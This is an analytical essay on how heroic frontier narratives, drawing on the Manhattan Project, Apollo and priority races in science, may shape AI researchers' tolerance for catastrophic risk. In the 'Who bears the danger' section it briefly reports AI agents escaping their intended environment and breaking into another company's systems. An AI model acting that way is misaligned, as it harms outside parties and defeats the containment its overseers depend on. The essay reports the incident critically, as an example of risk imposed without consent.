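# Heroic frontier narratives and researchers' tolerance for risk in AI development

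## The question and its background

Several leaders in the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say that it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, yet they continue to develop it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed "for much longer". He also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

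Staff below the top level have been blunter. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who was writing in support of a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

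Some critics doubt there is anything to explain, because they see the warnings as advertising that raises company valuations and invites rules that suit the dominant firms. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported this charge. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and military AI while executives grow rich. The Axios reporters had spoken for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly worried, though they conceded that outsiders cannot check the warnings. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan, made weeks before an expected share sale, is hard to explain as advertising. But people can sincerely believe a warning and also use it to help sell a product.

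If most of the warnings are sincere, the work may continue because of pay, competition and honest disagreement about the danger. It may also continue because researchers see themselves as taking part in something historic, and this changes which dangers they accept.

### Story, tolerance and warnings

A heroic frontier narrative is an account of research as a historic mission into unknown territory, which exceptional people undertake on humanity's behalf. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, gave an early example in May 1945, when he told a committee that the atomic bomb project was "a new relationship of man to the universe" and would affect people's lives far more than the discoveries of Copernicus. *Foreword* (Chadwick, 2021), a physicist's introduction to a collection on the bomb's science, quotes the remark and calls it prescient, "if somewhat grandiose". In a January 2026 essay quoted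 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei similarly wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Such an account may well be true; the atomic bomb, for example, did change history.

Risk tolerance is the chance and size of harm that a person will accept to continue the work. It differs from the person's estimate of how likely the harm is. Discounting a warning means giving it less weight than the same evidence would get if its source had no stake in the mission or its subject had no bearing on it. Rejecting a warning because the evidence is poor does not count as discounting.

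A person's estimate of a risk can change while their tolerance for it stays the same. Suppose an engineer sees a 5% chance that a planned training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, will end in disaster, and will go ahead only if the chance is below 10%. A colleague then brings test results that are four times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds of disaster rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a chance of about 17%, so the engineer stops.

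If the engineer comes to see the work as a historic mission but keeps the same limit and reads the results the same way, the run still stops. If only the limit changes, rising to 20%, the run goes ahead even though the engineer still puts the chance of danger at 17%. If only the reading changes, and the engineer treats the results as twice as likely under danger instead of four times, the odds of danger are 2:19, or a chance of about 9.5%. That is below the original limit, so the run also goes ahead.

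Someone who saw only the decision could not tell whether it came from the higher limit or the discounted warning. The difference matters because an independent assessor might correct a misread test result but would not change a limit of 20%. Staying in a job is also poor evidence of how much risk a researcher will accept. Hubinger may think that the danger would be at least as great without Anthropic's alignment team, and may want it to be far lower than 10%.

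### Who bears the danger

Researchers can endanger themselves, as a chemist handling plutonium does. They can also endanger people who have agreed to take part, such as the three astronauts who died in a 1967 test early in the Apollo programme. Television Academy's *Space Program and Television* recounts that their deaths revived the theme of the astronaut as hero. Finally, researchers can endanger people who were never asked. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, spread fallout over New Mexico. Congress eventually ordered a study of the cancer risk, which took seven years and came out in 2020, as Chadwick notes. In a smaller case in 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*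 (2026).

Some cases fall in between. In a comment beneath *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein mentions builders who died in ordinary site accidents, such as being run over by a cement truck, without knowing that they were working on an atomic project. They had accepted the hazards of a building site, but it is unclear whether they would have accepted them for the sake of a bomb.

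People admire courage largely because the brave person bears the harm if things go wrong. A researcher who would take a one-in-ten chance of death to see cancer cured has revealed a personal preference that a stranger may not share. The researcher would die along with everyone else if humanity went extinct, which is some evidence of sincerity but doesn't give the researcher permission to risk other people's lives. Similarly, a driver who speeds with passengers in the car needs their consent, even though the driver would be in the crash too.

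One serious reply is that governments expose people to risk all the time without asking each of them, and that holding a technology back also harms people who were never asked, such as patients who die waiting for a cure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This reply defeats any rule that everyone exposed must agree first, because hardly any new technology could meet it. But it does not follow that the developers should decide. Legislatures set the rules for roads and power stations, and voters can replace the legislators. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likens the heads of AI companies to an American president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because in both cases one person makes decisions that could eventually harm millions. Amodei agrees that society "must have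 a say in how this technology is used", but this concedes less than giving society a say in whether companies build it.

### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946 and, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. The project grew out of fear of a German bomb. In August 1939, Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that such weapons were conceivable and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt approved research that October. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, the Allies feared a German bomb until an investigation in 1944, and Germany was little closer to building one at the end of the war than at the start. The race that justified the project had been mostly one-sided, but the people running the project did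 not know that for most of its duration.

In the Manhattan Project, Oak Ridge in Tennessee supplied enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State supplied plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. Wellerstein finds from personnel records that the workforce peaked at 125,310 in 1944, and estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand workers at most. The project cost $2 billion, a little under 1% of US spending on the war. Gosling credits it with giving later American "big science" its organisational model of large, costly, hierarchical teams, usually with state or corporate money and a fixed goal.

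Supervisors told workers only what they needed to know, according to the Nuclear Museum, though J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, insisted on weekly meetings where scientists could talk freely. The museum's companion article, *Spotlight*, adds that the vast majority of workers did not know the project's aim. Most Americans learned of the project on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. So a story about a historic scientific mission could have motivated only the few who knew what the mission was, and the rest had to be motivated by other things, such as general patriotism or a steady job.

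### Apollo

Apollo, the American programme to land people on the Moon, ran from 1961 to 1972 and made six landings. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets" there. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the cost at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Private firms and universities did most of the work. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* counts 36,500 contractor employees in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965.

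Prestige was an open motive for Apollo. A chapter in NASA's *Managing America to the Moon* gives the program's rationales as "pride, prestige, and Cold War competition". Congress also required NASA to report its activities freely to the world. According to the website What It Means to Be American, many engineers and astronauts resisted live television from the Moon as a waste of weight and attention, but the agency's head of public affairs overruled them. Apollo is a useful comparison with the Manhattan Project because it had all the elements of the heroic story, but its gravest dangers fell mainly on volunteers and its failures happened in public view.

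### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. These companies are businesses with private owners or shareholders. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly seeking more than $1 trillion.

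They are also racing. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). OpenAI anticipated this problem in its founding charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

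Comparisons with the bomb are now widespread in policy debate, as Gibbons shows; the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The likeness is loose because one government paid for the atomic bomb and decided what to do with it, whereas several companies sell AI to the public while they develop the next version. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner 2026) compares worried AI researchers with Manhattan Project scientists who felt powerless to limit what they were making. That description fits many employees but fits Amodei much less well, because a chief executive can delay a model. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed one by at least six weeks.

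### From story to decision

The suspicion that a sense of mission leads researchers to accept more danger combines five separate claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

First, people would have to join and stay because of the story. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. The claim would be weaker if recruits came mostly for pay or interesting problems, or if those who came for the mission left as readily as others when the news was bad. People who took the job for money and came to care about the mission later were not recruited by it, although it may help to keep them there.

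The story would then have to make stopping seem pointless. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Competition alone could produce the same belief. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might all prefer to slow down, but none of which can risk doing so alone. If outsiders with no attachment to the mission judge the race just as unstoppable, the story adds nothing to the explanation. Not all insiders think the pace is fixed, either. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,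 reproduced an early count that put the signatories at about 4% of staff at three companies and nearly 10% at Anthropic, where talk of mission is prominent.

Next, the story would have to raise the value people place on success. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The claim that the story has this effect would be weaker if experiments found that grander promises didn't change people's judgements of a technology, or if evidence showed that researchers expected the same benefits before they adopted the story.

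For the claim to hold, the higher value researchers place on success must determine the odds of catastrophe they tolerate. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, someone who weighs expected gains against expected losses breaks even at a 10% chance of catastrophe. Doubling the value of success raises the break-even point to about 18%, with no new evidence about the danger. The claim fails if researchers hold to a fixed safety limit however valuable success becomes, or if they never weigh the odds and just keep pace with rivals.

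Finally, commitment to the mission would have to make researchers discount warnings about their own project, giving them less weight than equally good evidence about someone else's. Marks's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" is evidence against a simple version of this claim, in which the people most invested in the work see the least danger. The remark is one insider's impression, and a person can voice general alarm about AI while dismissing a particular test result. But if it is accurate, many senior researchers believe the warnings, and their reason for continuing must be what they think stopping would achieve or how much risk they will accept.

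## How research comes to be told as a historic mission

Scientists and politicians described research as a heroic mission long before AI companies existed, often when asking for money. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office, how the country could carry its wartime science into peacetime. According to Carnegie Science, the research institution Bush also led, Roosevelt wanted to know how to share what scientists had learned in the war, fight disease, support public and private research, and find young talent.

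Bush (1945), in *Science the Endless Frontier*, compared science to the settlement of the American West, calling it "a largely unexplored hinterland for the pioneer who has the tools". He used the comparison to argue for government funding. The government had once given land to settlers and opened the seas to merchant ships, he wrote, and since those frontiers had mostly closed, it should now help open the scientific one. He promised better health, more jobs, security and a richer culture in return. Scientists loved the report, and according to ScienceBlog it helped bring about the National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950.

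President Kennedy used the same image for Apollo. At Rice University in Houston in September 1962, he said that what had been the furthest outpost of the old Western frontier would become the furthest outpost of a new frontier of science and space. He called the voyage to the Moon the most dangerous and greatest adventure ever undertaken, and said that Americans chose such goals "not because they are easy, but because they are hard". Kennedy made the danger part of the appeal, whereas Bush had presented the frontier mainly as a source of rewards. Someone who admires a project partly for its danger will not treat new evidence of danger simply as a reason to stop.

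Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, predicted in a 1961 article in *Science* that historians would see rockets, particle accelerators and research reactors as the monuments of the twentieth century, much as they see the pyramids and Notre-Dame as the monuments of earlier societies. He meant this partly as a warning, because those societies had strained themselves to build monuments for prestige and to please their priests. Weinberg thought that big science encouraged publicity-seeking and bureaucracy, and he wanted the country to put problems of human welfare ahead of sending people into space. He ran a very large laboratory himself, so at least some people who work on grand projects can evidently still see their costs.

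In *On the Frontier of Science* (2013), the rhetoric scholar Leah Ceccarelli studied how the biologist Edward O. Wilson, the geneticist Francis Collins and President George W. Bush used the frontier image, and argued that it carries unwanted associations. A frontier suggests lone explorers, rivals who may stake a claim first, and land free for the taking, so a scientist who uses the word may undercut an appeal for cooperation. Ceccarelli's method, close reading, can show what a metaphor implies but not how many scientists come to think that way. The image also leaves out the people who already lived in the American West and suffered much of the harm from its settlement. Describing AI as unexplored territory can similarly draw attention away from people who never agreed to its development.

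### How a promise becomes a requirement

In the 1990s Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of technology, described what they called a promise–requirement cycle, in which promises come to bind the people who make them. Researchers promise, usually in broad terms, that a field will deliver something valuable, and funders pay for the work. The researchers must then show progress, so they turn the promise into technical targets, and other laboratories and firms begin to plan around those targets. By this point, a researcher who asks whether the goal is worth pursuing appears to be failing to deliver, and a firm that stays out risks falling behind.

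They illustrated it with membrane technology, which uses thin filters to separate one substance from another. Dutch scientists and officials began to speak of scattered lines of filter research as a single promising field, and the field took shape partly because they had described it that way. This did not require anyone to see filters as humanity's destiny. The cycle can run without a heroic story, although one may attract more money and make retreat more embarrassing.

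Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed such studies in 2006, calling the field the sociology of expectations. They argued that shared expectations attract allies and coordinate people who may never have met. They also described how inflated hopes often give way to disappointment.

The Manhattan Project shows how money already spent can become a new reason to finish a project. When Vannevar Bush obtained Roosevelt's approval to expand the work, he guessed that it would cost $400 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It eventually cost five times as much, and secrecy hid the overrun. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed. By then the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, so the original reason for the project had largely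 gone.

Funders with other priorities can still resist the pressure created by van Lente and Rip's cycle. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it.

Governments have made promises of this kind about AI. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) cite Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such visions lock governments into pursuing them, because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

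Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised people. They concluded that all three camps treat the path of AI as predetermined. That seems too strong, because they also report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt or strictly regulate development, and that the Distributed AI Research Institute believes people can reject harmful systems. Both positions assume that people still have a choice.

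AI companies also have obligations to investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that if a company tried to stop, its staff would leave for competitors, its valuation would collapse and its investors would sue. These pressures would exist whatever the executives believed about their place in history. The promise–requirement cycle is therefore partly a rival to the heroic explanation, because people may carry on to meet their commitments long after the story behind them has stopped motivating them.

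### Visionaries and charismatic leaders

Before a government adopts a vision of the future, a small group usually has to promote it. In a 2015 study of synthetic biology, the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner used the term "vanguard visions" for futures that such groups pursue before wider society accepts them. He was building on the work of Sheila Jasanoff, whose term "sociotechnical imaginary" refers to a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions have made stable. OpenAI's founders were a vanguard in this sense in 2015, when few people outside the field took AGI seriously.

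A leader can make a vision part of an organisation's daily work. In a 2000 article, Charles Thorpe and Steven Shapin examined how this happened at Los Alamos. The sociologist Max Weber had contrasted bureaucratic authority, which comes from rules and offices, with charismatic authority, which comes from followers' belief in someone's extraordinary qualities. Los Alamos was a large organisation under military control, yet its scientists remembered the personal qualities of its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, as what held it together.

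Thorpe and Shapin attributed this to how much the formal rules left unsettled. Academic scientists had to work under military security, and they disagreed with the army about how freely they should talk and who should decide what. Oppenheimer eased these conflicts largely by attending meetings, visiting laboratories and grasping technical problems quickly. The physicist Victor Weisskopf recalled that his presence gave people "a sense of direct participation". On this account, Oppenheimer and his colleagues produced his charisma together, because the laboratory needed somebody in the role of charismatic leader.

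Much of the evidence consists of recollections. Many of the scientists recorded theirs after the bomb had worked, Oppenheimer had become famous, and the government had revoked his security clearance in 1954. Admiration and sympathy for him may have coloured what they remembered.

Anthropic offers a present-day parallel. Amodei leads his staff with essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). The talks are jokingly nicknamed "Dario Vision Quests", which suggests that staff do not listen with simple reverence, though they may still follow the visions they joke about.

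### The bomb in the language of AI companies

AI researchers use "frontier" in a drier sense than Vannevar Bush did, to mean the most capable models of the moment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) repeats a definition from a July 2023 paper on regulation, which limited "frontier AI" to highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. A company that says it works at the frontier is therefore both claiming a distinction and admitting to a danger. But critics and regulators use the word too, so a researcher's use of it is weak evidence that they feel like a pioneer.

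The influence of the atomic bomb is easier to trace. Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a Pulitzer Prize-winning history, became popular among AI researchers in 2023. That July, Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that a generation of them treated it like a Bible. Amodei has also recommended it.

The physicist Isidor Rabi, who took part in the events Rhodes describes, called the book "an epic worthy of Milton". In a 1990 review, the historian Barton Hacker saw this epic quality as part of the problem, complaining that experiments fill many more pages than the construction of production plants, and that Rhodes often reduces an enterprise the size of the prewar American car industry to a clash between a physicist's views and a soldier's. AI researchers who know the bomb mainly from Rhodes will have read a lot about brilliant physicists making fateful decisions and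 much less about the organisation that employed half a million people, so it would be natural for them to identify with the physicists. But Rhodes also describes the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in excruciating detail, and a reader could easily finish the book more frightened than inspired.

*Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) searches Rhodes's book for why scientists kept building a weapon they feared. It finds their reasons "eerily similar" to some arguments AI developers make today, and concludes that people are extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is feasible. But if AI developers learned from Rhodes how thoughtful people justify dangerous work, their arguments would resemble the physicists' even if the two situations had little in common. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence than if the developers had never read the book.

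In a 2023 *New York Times* profile by Cade Metz, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the company's ambition to the Manhattan Project, paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible, and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. When Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out that July, Altman wrote that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it had missed the mark.

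a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from a venture capital firm, takes a different lesson from the film, namely that everything that followed became inevitable once the technology existed. On this view, even Truman's order to drop the bomb was part of a mechanism already in motion. Yet a president who gives an order could have withheld it. Altman's paraphrase has a similar effect one stage earlier, because if technology happens whenever it is possible, no inventor is really responsible for inventing it.

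Amodei has been unusually open about wanting to inspire people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he explained that he had described AI's benefits in an earlier essay because people needed "something inspiring to fight for", which neither enthusiasts nor safety advocates had given them. He then presented the risks as a campaign, with a "battle plan" and an appeal to humanity's nobility. But he also warned against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and allowed that AI might advance much more slowly than he expected.

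He is less consistent about inevitability. He rejects the belief that doom is inevitable, calling it false and self-fulfilling, but in the same essay he calls humanity's "rite of passage" inevitable. That belief could also be self-fulfilling, because fewer people will try to prevent the arrival of powerful AI if enough of them think nobody can. Every young person has to go through a rite of passage to grow up, so the comparison also makes a decision not to build the technology look like a refusal to become an adult.

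### A Manhattan Project for AI

Governments also began to use the comparison in their planning. Gibbons recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race towards advanced AI. The National Interest (2025) described the Trump administration as "enamored of the analogy" but argued that China was the one applying the lessons of the bomb.

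On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for speeding up research with AI. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 important scientific challenges, and 270 days to try to show that the platform worked on one of them. In van Lente and Rip's terms, a historic promise had become a set of deadlines, which officials had to meet whether or not the comparison inspired them. But the order could not appropriate money, and while the Manhattan Project had one product and one customer, the Genesis Mission was meant to help with many kinds of research.

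Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, moves further from the original Manhattan Project. The paper calls for an "Information Manhattan Project" to connect automated laboratories and let them share their results, including failed experiments. In Ding's hypothetical example, a battery laboratory rejects a chemical because it does not dissolve well enough, and an AI system with access to the record suggests that a laboratory working on glucose sensors try it. Ding's project has no enemy and would not build a weapon. It would also depend on sharing information widely, which the army went to great lengths to prevent in the original. Ding keeps only the Manhattan Project's scale and a vocabulary of reactors and chain reactions, which suggests that the name now serves mainly to signal that a proposal is important and needs a lot of resources.

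Some people expect AI development to copy the Manhattan Project much more closely. In a 2024 memo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project later in the decade. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues that most technologies with military uses, such as electricity and computing, have stayed largely in private hands, and that a government can protect its secrets by controlling only the last steps of production. Private companies still build the leading American models, which so far supports this argument.

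### Whether the comparison fits

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, systematically reviewed how scholars compare AI to nuclear technology. She searched two academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work on AI and nuclear governance, and followed up the reference lists. She kept 43 works that used nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for governing AI. These works dealt with four problems: how to control a new technology early, how to manage rivalry between states, what international institutions to build, and how to regulate safety at home.

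Hatz found that comparing AI to nuclear weapons helps scholars in three ways. It gives them concepts, such as deterrence, which some have adapted to rivalry between AI powers. It also gives them warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The plan failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a plan for AI that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Finally, the history makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered handing control of the bomb to an international body.

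Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology point out that AI is software with many civilian uses, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors would find it much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two are not much alike, because researchers can learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy might fail for AI.

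This is a good answer to critics who call the comparison useless, but a weaker one to critics who call it harmful. Nuclear history can make bold proposals for a race respectable as easily as bold proposals for international control, as the 2024 commission's recommendation shows. Hatz's selection also leans towards people who find the comparison helpful, because she excluded works that discussed it without making recommendations. A scholar who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach would have had little reason to write a paper that qualified.

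Gibbons argues that the comparison misdirects AI policy. She accepts that it highlights the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. But a nuclear weapon kills people directly, while much of the harm from an AI model would come later, when malicious people use a product a company has already released. Nuclear weapons offer no precedent for giving the public a powerful and adaptable capability. Officials who think of AI mainly as a bomb could therefore concentrate on rival states and stolen secrets, and pay too little attention to ordinary product launches.

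The two projects also differ in how clearly their builders could define success. By the time Los Alamos opened in 1943, Enrico Fermi's team had already produced a controlled chain reaction in Chicago, and the army was paying for a bomb that would either explode or not. Developers of AGI do not agree on what would count as having built it. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that both efforts need massive infrastructure, but that today's AI race relies on known mathematics and model designs, unlike the work of the wartime laboratories. This fairly describes how companies make models more capable, but they can know how to do that without knowing how the models will behave. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence concerns the models' behaviour.

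### Public speech and private motive

Essays, speeches and executive orders can show that the heroic story is common, who tells it and what they use it to ask for. They are much poorer evidence of why anyone does the work. In November 1962, two months after his speech at Rice, Kennedy was taped in a White House meeting telling James Webb, the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space". He wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and said the spending made no sense otherwise. Someone who had only the Rice speech would have thought he had an explorer's motives. The engineers could still have believed the speech, so Kennedy's private indifference does not settle what motivated them.

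Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about how deeply AI executives hold their beliefs. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic build long-running AI agents because their leaders believe in salvation through technology. He reasons that money cannot be the explanation, since the companies could drop such agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. His argument would be much weaker if customers turned out to pay well for agents. The New Republic concludes from the modest safeguards AI leaders propose that they do not truly expect civilisation to be in danger within a year or two, because people who did would do more.

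Amodei does not seem to assume that his employees share his sense of mission. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, wrote that Amodei was reportedly concerned that new recruits had come for other reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a company with true believers, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can) and people hoping to profit from the stock-market listing. All of them can hear the same talk twice a month. Learning what motivates each of them requires other evidence, such as private letters, anonymous surveys, and decisions to give up money or standing.

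## Curiosity, prestige and loyalty to the cause

Someone who works on a dangerous technology may want to find out whether it is possible, to be known as the person who made it, or to serve a cause. Most researchers probably have more than one of these motives, but each leads to different behaviour. If a rival laboratory published the answer first, a curious researcher could still enjoy reading it, one who wanted the credit would have lost it, and one loyal to a cause would mainly care which side the rival was on.

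### Curiosity

In April 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer gave the best-known account of curiosity getting ahead of judgement, at a government hearing about his security clearance. The hearing was held partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reproduces the testimony. In October 1949 a committee of scientists that Oppenheimer chaired had advised the Atomic Energy Commission against the programme, even though its members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote that the bomb was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

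In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer told the hearing that he could not imagine the committee taking the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it knew by 1951. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said the atomic bomb had gone the same way, but doubted that all his colleagues would agree. Three days later he added that the 1949 design had been "a tortured thing", so people could argue that they did not want it even if they could have it.

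An elegant hydrogen bomb would have killed just as many people as a clumsy one. If the scientists objected less only because the design was elegant, curiosity had raised the harm they would accept. But the new design also made it more likely that the Soviet Union could build such a bomb, and so less likely that American restraint would prevent one. Oppenheimer said in the same testimony that stopping the Russians had probably been "wholly beyond our power". Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, called Teller's idea "a stroke of genius" in testimony reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He thought that knowing of it in 1949 might have changed his view, because he had been hoping to prove that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb.

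The order of events also counts against curiosity as the main explanation. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, about a year before the new design. Oppenheimer testified that after the 1949 report his committee never again raised the moral and political issues, or questioned the basic decisions it worked under. The members may have accepted that the president had decided. Oppenheimer also had a reason to describe his change of mind as a response to better physics, since the board was judging his loyalty. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that under cross-examination he conceded that the statement he had signed opposed the whole programme, not just a rushed version of it.

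Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, echoed Oppenheimer in 2015. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a conversation at a conference between Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

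In the same conversation, Hinton said he did not expect AI to succeed before 2070, when he would be 122. He was admitting that he put curiosity ahead of harm that others might do decades later. This is weak evidence about researchers who expect AGI within a few years.

Hinton's later behaviour suggests that his curiosity had limits. He announced his resignation from Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and told the BBC the next day that some of the threats posed by chatbots were "quite scary" (Fortune, 2023). In an interview with The New Yorker he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". He had come to think that AI might overtake people much sooner than he had expected, and this was apparently enough to make him leave. However, he was 75 and had already made the discoveries that made him famous, so he was giving up much less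 than a 30-year-old researcher with an unsolved problem would have been.

### Credit for being first

Hinton's fame also illustrates the reward scientists can expect for a major discovery. In a 1957 article, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists' main reward is recognition, and that most of it goes to whoever makes a discovery first. When scientists publish their findings, they give them away and keep only the credit. He thought the bitter disputes over who had been first arose from the rules of science rather than from vanity, because modest scientists also joined in, as did bystanders who had nothing to gain.

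Merton later collected 264 cases of several scientists making the same discovery independently. If rivals are that common, a scientist who spends six months checking whether a result is dangerous may lose the credit for it, and the delay protects hardly anyone because somebody else publishes the result almost as soon.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the penalty for coming second in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists deposit each structure in a public database, where it stays hidden until around the time of publication. Hill and Stein used these records to find 1,611 races between teams that had finished the same structure without seeing each other's work. The losing teams still received much of the credit. Their papers got 21% fewer citations than the winners' and were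 nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal.

Scientists expect coming second to be much worse than the data suggest. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average expected a scooped paper to lose 59% of its citations. They also estimated a 27% chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication, whereas the database suggested 3%. Multiplying the scientists' two estimates gives an expected loss of about 16% of a submitted paper's citations, compared with less than 1% on the measured figures. Some of the gap may arise because respondents imagined more competitive projects than the database average, but Hill and Stein still found pessimism when they compared the answers with more similar cases.

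Such fears can change how carefully people work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist who can improve a project by spending longer on it, but doing so gives rivals more time to publish first. Suppose another month of checks would make a paper 3% more valuable, and there is a 10% chance that a rival publishes during that month. If coming second reduces the paper's value by 21%, waiting loses about 2% on average, so the checks are worth doing. If the scientist believes the reduction is 59%, waiting seems to lose about 6%, so the scientist publishes without the extra checks.

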